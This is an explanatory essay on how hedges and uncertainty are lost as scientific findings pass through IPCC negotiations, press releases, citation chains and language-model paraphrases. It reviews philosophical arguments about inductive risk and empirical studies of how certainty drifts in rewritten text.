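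Hai counted a country that asked for a change as opposing the draft wording, and one that resisted the change as supporting it. He then scored each pair of countries on each statement by whether they had taken the same side, opposite sides or neither. He also assigned each statement a degree of uncertainty based on its IPCC rating.

The main division at the IPCC was between long-industrialised large polluters, such as the United States, and emerging ones, such as India, rather than between large polluters and the countries that climate change threatens most. A country's general position on the American-led world order, estimated from its record in the United Nations General Assembly, accounted for 48% of the variation in where it stood at the IPCC, while its emissions accounted for only 13%.

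These rival groups clashed less over uncertain statements than over certain ones. Hai's explanation is that when the science is uncertain, large polluters can agree to stress the doubt because both sides gain from it, but once the science is settled, they can only argue over who is to blame.

The effect is small. The United States and Saudi Arabia took the same side on 14 statements and opposite sides on 22, and said nothing to each other about the remaining 538. Even for the countries furthest apart, moving from the most certain statements to the least certain would be like removing about two such disagreements. The estimate for those countries is also imprecise. Hai calls this evidence suggestive.

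Hai's study still gives authors a reason to doubt that they can avoid trouble by choosing firm findings. A well-established statement about which countries have emitted the most may cause a longer argument than a tentative one about rainfall. But Hai could study only statements that authors had put into the draft. If they had left out the uncertain findings that would have caused the worst disputes, the remaining uncertain ones would seem less contentious than uncertain findings generally are.

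### How much selection explains

Selection is the most likely reason low ratings became so scarce in the three special reports. Authors told Janzwood they chose the firmer findings, and low ratings became scarcer in documents the authors wrote themselves. Merging and conversion between scales must account for some of the change, but nobody has measured how much.

Selection does not explain the nuclear press release or the white paper on Iraq well. Their drafters kept the claims but changed the wording, so comparing the two versions of a sentence shows what they left out. Selection also does not rule out advocacy pressure, as James Ramey's part in the Reactor Safety Study showed.

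Comparing the policymakers' summary with summaries that no government has to approve would help separate the effect of a page limit from the effect of expected objections. The chapters' executive summaries are close to such a comparison, but their authors know that the policymakers' summary will draw on them. Authors could instead write two summaries of the same length, one for other scientists and one for governments. If they kept more low-confidence findings in the one for scientists, the difference would roughly measure how much the audience mattered.

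### Which way the omissions lean

These counts can't show whether selection makes the climate look more or less dangerous. A low-confidence finding may be a warning that an ice sheet could collapse or a suggestion that farmers will adapt easily. Omitting either one lowers the number of low ratings by one, though losing the warning reassures readers and losing the suggestion alarms them. Leaving the flood out of the dam report's summary made it both more certain and less frightening. To find out what IPCC authors do in general, someone would have to record whether each omitted finding suggested more danger or less.

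Governments can also use selection to keep out well-supported findings. During the approval of the 2023 synthesis report, Finland wanted to say that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes reports of similar lobbying over meat and machines that capture carbon dioxide. Omitting a well-supported finding lowers the summary's overall certainty, the opposite of the effect when authors leave out weak findings.

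People may then treat the omission as a finding. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over that year's United Nations climate talks, claimed there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels to keep warming below 1.5°C. Hai argues that it could say this partly because the IPCC's latest volume on cutting emissions mentioned such a phase-out only once, in passing. Fossil-fuel producers had successfully lobbied to remove other references during the approval process. A spokesperson for the talks later defended the claim by saying the Emirates were simply "quoting the science".

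## When a finding may be stated without its hedge

The IPCC lets its authors drop the qualifier when the evidence for a finding is overwhelming, because a hedge on a settled fact, such as that coal burns, suggests a doubt that nobody has. Findings that have good support but could still be wrong are harder to handle. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can state such a finding plainly without also judging how much harm a mistake would do.

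### How sure is sure enough

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept a claim. Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical tests does not avoid the problem. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's statement that there was "nothing sacred" about it. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

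Someone deciding whether to act on a warning must weigh the loss from a false alarm, F, against the loss from a miss, M. If the probability of the danger is p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F from acting and p × M from doing nothing. Acting is therefore better on average when p is greater than F / (F + M).

Suppose the water ministry in the dam example must decide whether to evacuate the town during a week of heavy rain. A needless evacuation would cost 2 million dollars. If the dam collapsed, leaving people at home would cost 98 million dollars more than moving them. The ministry should therefore evacuate if the chance of a collapse is above 2%. At 5%, the expected loss is 4.9 million dollars from staying and 1.9 million from leaving. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%, and everyone should stay at a 5% chance of collapse.

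Like Sagan's argument from precaution, a 5% chance that the dam will collapse is a good reason to act, but it doesn't justify dropping the hedge. An announcement that the dam will collapse would be false 19 times out of 20. The mayor can order an evacuation while truthfully telling people that the dam will probably hold, just as AI companies sometimes put a new model under stricter safeguards before they know whether it is dangerous.

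### Leaving the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) used the distinction between acting on a claim and accepting it to argue against Rudner. He argued that if accepting a claim requires judging how bad a mistake would be, as Rudner held, scientists should not accept or reject claims at all. They should report probabilities and let others decide what to do.

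Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Suppose the chance is one in 1,000. A doctor who thinks infecting a child is 10,000 times as bad as leaving the child unvaccinated should refuse the batch, because she can accept a risk of at most about one in 10,000. A vet who thinks infecting a pet monkey is 100 times as bad as leaving it unvaccinated should use the batch, because he can accept a risk of up to about one in 100. A scientist who reports the chance as one in 1,000 lets both of them decide correctly. Calling the vaccine safe would mislead the doctor, and calling it unsafe by her stricter standard would lead the vet to throw away vaccine he should use.

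At a British government briefing in 2020, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced action on the coronavirus lockdown, while Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, reported how many people each infected person was infecting (Thonemann, 2020). Whitty put the number between 0.5 and 0.9 and emphasised the uncertainty. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below one, so he could have said without a hedge that the epidemic was shrinking. But a minister deciding when to lift a lockdown also needs the range. At 0.5, a thousand new infections fall below a hundred after four rounds of transmission, whereas at 0.9 this takes 22.

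Scientists often know too little to give even a probability. Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) that they can still hedge in other ways. They can give a range, say what follows if some assumption holds, or report only that an outcome is possible. If a claim is still in doubt, they can weaken it further, until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns or plutonium is toxic. At the extreme, they can say they do not know. Betz thinks such hedging matters for democracy, because elected politicians should decide how much risk a country runs.

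Betz used the IPCC's 2010 guidance as a model. It distinguishes six states of knowledge and matches a type of statement to each. Under this guidance, authors who understand a process poorly should say so, and those who know only the rough size of an effect should not attach a probability to it. Betz did not claim that IPCC authors always follow this advice.

The range of plausible probabilities can change what a government should do. *Climate Change Assessments*, a paper on how policymakers might use IPCC findings, describes a cautious rule, called maximin expected utility, for people who have no good way of choosing among those probabilities. They work out the expected result of each option under every plausible probability, then choose the option whose worst expected result is best.

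Suppose repairing the dam costs 4 million dollars and prevents a collapse that would cost 50 million. The engineers put the chance of a collapse without repairs at 2 to 10%. A planner who uses the middle figure, 6%, expects to lose 3 million by doing nothing and so leaves the dam alone. A planner who follows the cautious rule uses 10%, expects to lose up to 5 million, and pays for the repairs. Either choice is reasonable, but a planner whose summary gives only "6%" can't apply the cautious rule.

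### The decisions inside a hedge

Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should just report a probability. He argued that reporting a probability of 5% means accepting the claim that it is 5%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept claims about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to his own view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to get from evidence to a probability, and that physics textbooks state their laws without probabilities.

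The Reactor Safety Study illustrates Rudner's point. Someone had to judge that its error factor of five was good enough to publish. That factor was far too small, and the harm from a mistake depended on how many people lived near reactors.

Scientists make some of these judgements long before anyone drafts a conclusion. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats fed dioxin, and regulators came to rely on its count of liver tumours in the females. A pathologist re-examined the study's slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different counts.

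The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted. In the published account, agreement among four or more counted as a consensus, so up to three experts could disagree about a slide without the final count showing it. A regulator who calculated a cancer risk from that count could not recover those dissents.

A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and the resulting rules may be too lax, while classing them all as cancer will raise false alarms, and industry may have to pay for unnecessary controls. Not telling the pathologist which rats had received dioxin would normally limit the influence of these concerns. It could not do so fully here because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, and most of the doubtful growths were in those rats. After the 1990 evaluation, which favoured a lower estimate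 of the danger, Maine relaxed its regulation.

The study was also too small to rule out a small risk at the lowest dose. Each dose went to only 50 female rats, and those on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the rats given none. If that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would still show no extra cancers about 60% of the time. Some scientists nonetheless took the result as a sign that small doses are safe. It is accurate to say that the study found no significant increase, but not that there is no increase.

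Betz would tell the scientists to publish all three counts and the risk that follows from each. That would be a real improvement and take little effort, but someone would still have to judge which doubts deserve a mention. Douglas argued in a later book, which Betz quotes, that calling an uncertainty unimportant is always a moral judgement. Betz replied that nobody needs to worry about doubts as remote as whether coal burns.

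He is right about coal, but few useful findings are that certain. "The dam could fail within 30 years" is nearly beyond dispute, but it doesn't help the ministry decide whether to spend 4 million dollars. Adding a probability makes the claim more useful but easier to get wrong. Scientists have to decide how much certainty to give up for usefulness, based on what readers need to know.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgements when they have to put their results into a form that policymakers can use. For example, an IPCC author who thinks the chance of an outcome is between 87 and 93% must choose between "likely", which is safer but vaguer, and "very likely", which may claim slightly too much. If the outcome is a flood, an author who fears complacency will prefer "very likely". Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in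 *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, likewise argue that no formal method can settle all the trade-offs in research.

The argument from inductive risk has therefore survived the replies, but it gives little support for dropping hedges. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, and Douglas wrote that clear assessments of uncertainty are "always helpful". A scientist whose values have influenced an estimate has even more reason to show readers its range.

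One test for whether a hedge can be dropped is whether the remaining doubt could change anyone's decision. If a finding has a 99.9% chance of being true, the doubt matters only to people for whom wrongly relying on it would be at least 999 times as bad as wrongly ignoring it, and there may be no such people. If the chance is 90%, the doubt matters to anyone for whom wrongly relying on it would be at least nine times as bad, which will often include a government department.

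### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Scientists who speak in public also have to hold people's attention. Schneider (1988), in an editorial for the journal Climatic Change, called the resulting conflict a "double ethical bind". Scientists fill their statements with caveats out of loyalty to the scientific method, but they also promote their own views because they want a better world. He wrote that scientists who promote their views must openly admit their values.

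He described the conflict more bluntly to the journalist Jonathan Schell in Discover magazine in October 1989. He said scientists need media coverage to win public support, so they have to offer frightening scenarios and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He added that each scientist had to find a balance between "being effective and being honest", and he hoped "that means being both".

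Critics have quoted the passage ever since as proof that climate scientists exaggerate. The economist Julian Simon used it in 1996 in the newsletter of the American Physical Society (APS). DeSmog, a website that tracks misleading climate claims, shows that Simon's version includes a sentence that is not in the original, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". In a reply that APS also published, Schneider complained that his critics nearly always left out the phrase "double ethical bind" and the last line, about being both effective and honest. They also ignored his solutions, which were to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with longer articles and books that contain the caveats.

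Simon's edit removed the condition Schneider had put on his remark, which made Schneider sound as if he had already chosen a side in the dilemma he was describing. But when Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) printed a fuller version, the first reader to comment saw no substantial difference and thought Schneider was supporting unethical behaviour. That is unfair to the last line, where Schneider hopes scientists can be both effective and honest. Still, he did say that scientists "have to" play down their doubts, and his hope does not help a scientist who has time for only one sentence. His second solution also depends on people looking up the longer version. Sagan's caveats about nuclear winter were in Foreign Affairs, where few readers of his Parade article would have seen them.

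Scientists who want to be effective may understate a risk as well as overstate it. RealClimate discusses a "reverse" bind, in which scientists play down the worst cases because they believe that frightened people give up. They might leave out the top of a range, while scientists who think alarm is effective might leave out the bottom.

### Trust with and without full disclosure

The philosopher Stephen John has defended scientists who are not fully open with the public. Many people imagine that good science involves no personal judgement or quarrels. When they see how scientists work, as in the emails hackers stole from British climate researchers in 2009, they may conclude that sound research is corrupt. In such cases, openness lowers trust in findings that deserve it.

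This is a better argument for keeping drafts and emails private than for deleting a published range. A range is part of the finding, and people can understand that sea level may rise by 30 to 60 cm without knowing how a laboratory works. John's argument also applies only when the findings are reliable. The officials who removed "we judge" from the white paper on Iraq could have used it too, but they would have been protecting the public's trust in a mistaken finding.

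The economist Charles Manski worries about what happens to trust when experts leave out their doubts, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". The National Academies' *Communicating Uncertainty* summarises a talk in which he criticised the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts each proposed American law's effect on the budget over ten years as a single number, although nobody can foresee those effects precisely. Official figures for economic growth and poverty also usually come without a margin of error.

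Manski does not accuse the analysts of fraud. They may think members of Congress cannot cope with a range, or be reluctant to disturb a system in which both parties accept their numbers. He uses the term "conventional certitude" for a figure that everyone treats as true by custom. Such a figure can persist without a sponsor or campaigner asking for it, and may never have had a hedged version. His list also includes cases with a clearer motive, such as "model shopping", in which advocates look for a model that gives the answer they want.

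Manski warns that politicians may one day stop taking the budget forecasts at face value, and that the office will then have no credibility left. This is a prediction, though the NRC's public retreat from the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary gives it some support. He also notes that comparable British estimates include uncertainty, so a government can evidently work with it.

### How readers take hedged wording

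These arguments all depend on testable assumptions about readers. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what probability each likelihood term meant in sentences from IPCC reports. The IPCC defines "very likely" as 90% or more and "very unlikely" as 10% or less, but people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10%. Many did so even with the IPCC's conversion table in front of them. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentences gave the numbers next to the words, although many still missed the official range.

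So a hedge can survive every stage of drafting and still give readers the wrong idea of how certain a finding is. Someone who needs an 80% chance of a flood before moving house, and who takes "very likely" to mean 70%, will stay when the IPCC's own figure would justify leaving. Readers who misread "very unlikely" in the same way will think a disaster more probable than the IPCC meant. These results count against Betz's confidence that careful wording is enough and support Jeffrey's preference for numbers.

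Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty destroys trust. According to Teigen and Juanchich's summary in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, people trusted an estimate less when its author described it as uncertain in words, but they did not trust the source less. This is encouraging for Manski, because it suggests that an agency that adds a margin of error may make people doubt the number a little, which is often appropriate, without making them doubt the agency. The experiment does not test John's argument, because the participants did not see how the experts had worked or quarrelled.

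Teigen and Juanchich ran nine experiments with 2,784 people to compare plain statements with statements described as certain. In the first, participants imagined two men in a pub. Alfred says that a town is 50 miles away, while Bruno says of another town, "I am certain" that it is 50 miles away. 58% thought Alfred seemed more confident. In the other experiments, people often trusted plain statements more and thought they rested on better evidence. "It is certain" did better than "I am certain", which sounds more like a personal opinion.

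The word "certain" also made numbers less exact. Most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. People also thought other experts were more likely to agree with a climate scientist's prediction if it came without a claim of certainty.

These results support stating settled facts plainly. Keeping "virtually certain" in the IPCC's sentence about land warming faster than the ocean may have made the claim sound more disputed than it would have without a qualifier, as the German delegation had feared. But Teigen and Juanchich mostly tested the word "certain", so their results are weaker evidence about "may", "likely" or a numerical range. They also measured what people believe, and a plain sentence is just as persuasive when it is wrong, so a press officer who deletes "suggests" from a doubtful finding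 gives it the credibility of a settled fact.

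## How changes in certainty are measured, and what language models do to wording

Comparing a press release with the paper is enough to show that a press officer deleted "suggests". To find out how often this happens, and whether other people add as many hedges as they remove, researchers need a method they can apply consistently to hundreds of sentences. The quickest is to count hedging words, and the slowest is to follow one claim from paper to paper, which can show how a guess became an accepted fact.

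### Counting words and comparing drafts

The simplest method is to count how often words from a list of hedges appear in a set of documents. OncoDaily's *Bold Claims and Lost Nuances* (2023) describes a study that searched more than 2,600 research articles in the journal Science for about 50 terms, such as "could", "seem" and "approximately". The terms appeared 115.8 times per 10,000 words in 1997 and 67.42 times in 2021, a fall of 42%.

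The fall in hedging doesn't show that scientists began to overclaim. Valda Vinson, an editor at Science, suggested that authors may hedge less because editors now ask them for more supporting information, which could justify firmer wording. The journal had also moved more of its papers into the research-article format, which it once kept for a few landmark findings that may have needed more hedging. Ying Wei, who co-wrote the study, said it did not show why hedging fell. The articles of 1997 and 2021 make different claims on different evidence, so a count of hedges cannot distinguish a change in writing habits from better research. Counts of IPCC terms have the same weakness.

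Comparing drafts of one document avoids most of these problems, because the subject, the authors and much of the evidence stay the same. Such a comparison shows that the IPCC's caveat on sea level grew stronger between October 2006 and February 2007. But institutions often keep drafts secret, and the comparison misses anything the authors left out before the first surviving draft. New evidence can also arrive between drafts, as may have happened with the white paper on Iraq. And Mach and colleagues found that most edits to one IPCC summary had nothing to do with certainty.

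### Pairing sentences: from journal to newspaper

Researchers can study changes in certainty by comparing a claim in its source with a later sentence that repeats it. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories that covered the research. Twenty leading British universities issued the releases in 2011.

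They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: firmer advice to readers than the article gave, stronger claims about cause and effect, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. They rated claims about cause and effect on a seven-step scale. From lowest to highest, the steps were no statement, a statement that there was no relation, "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". If an article reported that drinking wine was associated with cancer and the press release said it might increase the risk, the release counted as exaggerated, because a correlation alone does not show what causes what. Counting hedging words would have rated the release as more cautious than the article, because the release adds "might".

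| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists mostly repeated exaggerations that universities had already made. The figures for cause and effect imply that roughly seven in ten of the exaggerated news stories followed an exaggerated press release. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Some journal articles may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist would each overstate them independently. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so copying is the more likely explanation.

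The universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating. Releases that exaggerated cause and effect led to at least one news story 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Releases that included a caveat about cause got slightly more coverage than those without, though few included one. The researchers could not test how the same release would have fared with different wording. An exaggerated release may have been about a duller study that would otherwise have had no coverage.

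Sumner and colleagues put most of the blame on competition between universities. They did not blame press officers alone, because scientists usually help to draft and approve the press releases. A university may have a motive to exaggerate a finding for publicity without caring what readers decide about wine. This is self-promotion rather than advocacy pressure, and a study of drift that recorded only the direction of the change would not distinguish the two.

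Pairing has its own weakness because it treats the source as the standard. A press release that repeats an overclaim in the journal article counts as accurate, while one that corrects an overly cautious article counts as exaggerated.

### Scoring certainty by machine

Each set of documents took Sumner and colleagues three to four hours to code, so later researchers tried to automate the work. One way is to train a classifier, a program that learns from sentences people have rated and then rates new ones. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one published classifier and retrained another. They had language models write a more certain and a less certain version of each of several hundred scientific findings, changing as few words as possible.

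The classifiers detected when a sentence became less certain but mostly missed when one became more certain. When a sentence said that findings "suggested" something, one classifier put the probability that it belonged in the "certain" class at 99.7%. Changing the verb to "strongly support" raised the figure to 99.9%, because the first score was already so high that it could barely increase. Anyone who measured drift with such a classifier would find many weakened claims and few strengthened ones, regardless of how the claims had actually changed.

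Belem and colleagues therefore compared the two sentences directly. They defined the certainty of a text, c, as a number from 0 to 1, and the certainty difference as

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text).

A positive δ means the rewriting made the claim more certain. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero.

Suppose an editor rewrites ten sentences. Four become more certain, one becomes less certain and five keep their certainty. The distortion rate is 50%, because half the sentences changed. The net rise is 40% minus 10%, or 30 percentage points. If two sentences had become more certain and two less certain, the distortion rate would have been 40% and the net rise zero, but those four sentences would still have misled readers. Neither figure measures the size of a change, so going from "may" to "probably" counts as much as going from "may" to "certainly".

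Nobody can measure c directly from a sentence, so Belem and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, as a judge. They labelled the two sentences "Text A" and "Text B" and did not tell the model which was the original. The model had to give its reasoning before choosing one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Language models sometimes favour a text because of its position, so they ran every comparison again with the order reversed. If the two answers agreed on the direction but not the size of the difference, they kept the milder one. If the answers contradicted each other, they counted the pair as a tie.

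They then gave the same task to American adults with university degrees. After they excluded nine people who failed quality checks, 129 remained, each of whom judged 20 pairs from a set of 240. Agreement among participants was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, even though they had all passed a screening test by choosing the majority's answer in at least four of five examples. GPT-5.4-mini's judgements correlated more strongly with the average human judgement (0.47) than a typical participant's did (0.34).

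Sumner's coders agreed far more often, with a score of 0.88 on a similar scale. They applied written rules, under which "can increase" always ranks above "might increase", while Belem's participants gave their own impressions. Written rules make coders consistent, but readers may still miss the differences the coders record. Because readers agree less, a score for one pair is unreliable, though an average over hundreds of pairs can still be informative.

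The judge also makes mistakes. In one X-ray report, a model changed a statement that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude" to "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid". The judge scored the rewrite as clearly more certain, though both versions express about the same doubt. In an early trial with 100 pairs written to be equally certain, the judge found a rise in certainty in nine and a fall in four. Some of those pairs may have differed, because people also disagreed about them. But the trial suggests that a small part of any measured rise could come from the judge's errors.

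### What rewriting did to certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five language models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased each sentence once. They also rewrote the scientific findings for The New York Times and the X-ray findings in simpler language for patients. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients |
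|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

In one X-ray report, the heart "appears top normal in size", which means it is at the upper limit of normal. A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size." A patient would understand the model's version more easily, but would not learn that the heart was nearly too big or that the radiologist had hedged.

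Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4-nano and Llama were about even on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered the certainty of the X-ray findings more often than it raised it. The originals were full of hedges, which left more room to raise certainty than to lower it. To check whether this explained the imbalance, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the sentences with the most certain quarter. On the scientific sentences, every model but GPT-5.4-nano made 50 to 75% of the least certain ones firmer and weakened only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones, so the hedges in the originals don't fully explain the imbalance.

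Journalists also make findings sound more certain, and the models may have copied their style. Claude and Gemini often wrote that scientists had "discovered" something. But only 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about the same findings were scored as differing in certainty from the original. The comparison is rough, because journalists had more context than one sentence and were not following the same instructions. News style also cannot explain the changes in certainty in plain paraphrases.

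Several people often handle the same text in turn, so Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. With the X-ray sentences, certainty kept increasing in later rounds. Claude Haiku had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly grew for any model. This may be because the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words, which left more to lose in later rounds, but the researchers did not establish the reason.

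Larger models did not reliably do better. On news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for GPT-5.4-nano (44.3%). Although the two GPT models had similar overall rates, they erred differently. GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 23.2% of the sentences and weakened about 21%, whereas GPT-5.4 strengthened 15.1% and weakened 31%. The tests ran between March and May 2026, so they do not cover later models.

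Instructions helped somewhat. The researchers added three in turn: keep the meaning, don't make anything up, and preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the last instruction removed the tendency towards greater certainty. Increases and decreases then roughly balanced, but the degree of certainty still changed in about four sentences in ten. An organisation that checked only whether its summaries were too confident on average would miss these changes.

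No sponsor or campaigner asked for any of these changes. Belem and colleagues tested whether models tended to strengthen the claims they were inclined to endorse when asked about them directly, and found no meaningful link. They suspect that models pick up the habits of news writing from their training texts, or that companies train them to sound helpful and decisive, but have tested neither idea. A consistent shift towards certainty therefore does not by itself show that an interested party influenced the wording.

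### Findings that leave no pair

Scoring whole documents is harder, because a summary can merge or drop findings. Belem and colleagues tried it with 500 abstracts of academic papers from 2020. The judge first matched each original finding to a passage in the new text, then compared their certainty. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 15 to 25% of the matched findings, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. This tendency towards greater certainty was stronger than for single sentences, but nobody has checked the matching step against human readers.

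Any method based on pairs leaves out findings that have no match. Suppose the ten sentences in the editor's example came from a report with 14 findings, and the editor omitted the other four. The distortion rate would still be 50% and the net rise 30 points, whether those four were trivial or were the report's main doubts. To measure selection, a researcher has to list the omitted findings separately, with the certainty of each.

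### Summaries that apply to everyone

A summary can also overstate a finding by broadening it, without sounding more emphatic. "The drug helped 60% of the patients in the trial" and "the drug helps patients" are both firm statements, but the second covers everyone who might take the drug. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such broadening in 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals.

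A summary counted as overgeneralised if, unlike the original, it left out a quantity such as "60%" or "many", changed a result from the past to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Across all models, the odds of containing a general claim of this kind were twice as high for summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves. Three versions of Claude showed no clear difference from the originals, while ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

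The measure is strict enough that changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as a generalisation, though many careful writers would make that change. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified but did not judge which ones were. For the medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not clearly more general than the articles, but the odds of a general claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Experts can evidently shorten a paper without widening its claims, so the need to be brief does little to justify the models' broader claims.

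Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made their summaries more general. General claims appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts, in 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them after a plain request, and in 80% after a request for accuracy. Belem's most useful instruction named what to preserve, which may be why it worked better than a broad request for accuracy. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and measures.

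Two studies disagree about whether it helps to lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a general claim were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, and suggested using a lower temperature. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased distortion, mostly by adding certainty. Until someone tests for both general claims and changes in certainty on the same models, an organisation has no good reason to rely on this setting to protect its hedges.

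### Language models and IPCC reports

AI tools have an obvious appeal for the IPCC, which has hundreds of authors and tens of thousands of papers to read. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, name three possible uses: finding relevant papers, drafting the synthesis of their findings, and answering readers' questions about the finished report. The IPCC's member governments would have to approve any comprehensive policy on their use by consensus. The paper explores possible futures, including widespread use and a public backlash, but does not measure how many IPCC authors already draft with these tools.

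The third use does not depend on the IPCC's permission. People already paste its text into chatbots and ask what it means, and Buck and colleagues warn that this could dilute its careful wording on uncertainty and confidence. The results on scientific and medical sentences make that concern reasonable, but neither group of researchers tested the IPCC's official terms. Chatbots might keep a rating such as "medium confidence" more often than an ordinary "may", because it looks like a technical label, or they might drop it first when a reader asks for plain English. This would be easy to test, since a program can search the output for the rating.

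Buck and colleagues suggest that the IPCC could offer an official chatbot that reproduces paragraphs word for word. This would preserve the hedges within each paragraph, but the chatbot would still select which paragraphs to show. They also suggest that groups with an agenda could generate rival "shadow" assessments from the same literature. Software that drafts chapters could, however, keep a log of each step for reviewers to check. The log would show who changed a sentence and when, which the Senate's investigators could not determine for the white paper on Iraq.

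### Following a claim through its citations

Showing how a whole field came to believe something takes more than a comparison of two texts. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected every statement of this belief in English-language papers indexed by PubMed, a database of medical research. He found 242 papers and 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

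Ten of the papers contained the most important experimental data. Four supported the belief, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six reported on a total of 35 patients examined by independent laboratories. These laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands. Of the 214 citations to the ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Nobody had refuted the other six, but later papers rarely cited them, including papers from the laboratory behind the belief, which had itself produced some of the unfavourable data.

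Reviews then multiplied the chains of citation supporting the claim. If ten papers cite one review, and the review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 54 chains, made up of the 14 single citations and the 40 paths from a paper through the review to an experiment. Only the four experiments contain data, so a reader who takes the number of chains as a measure of evidence, rather than of repetition, will be badly misled. In the real network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group carried 95% of all chains.

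Greenberg also found that hedges were dropped when papers were cited. One experimental paper had proposed that the amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating outright that the deposits come before other damage. Some version of this claim appeared in 27 papers, as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and nine of the 37 citations given for it were to papers that did not discuss the timing. In another case, researchers had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this as confirmation.

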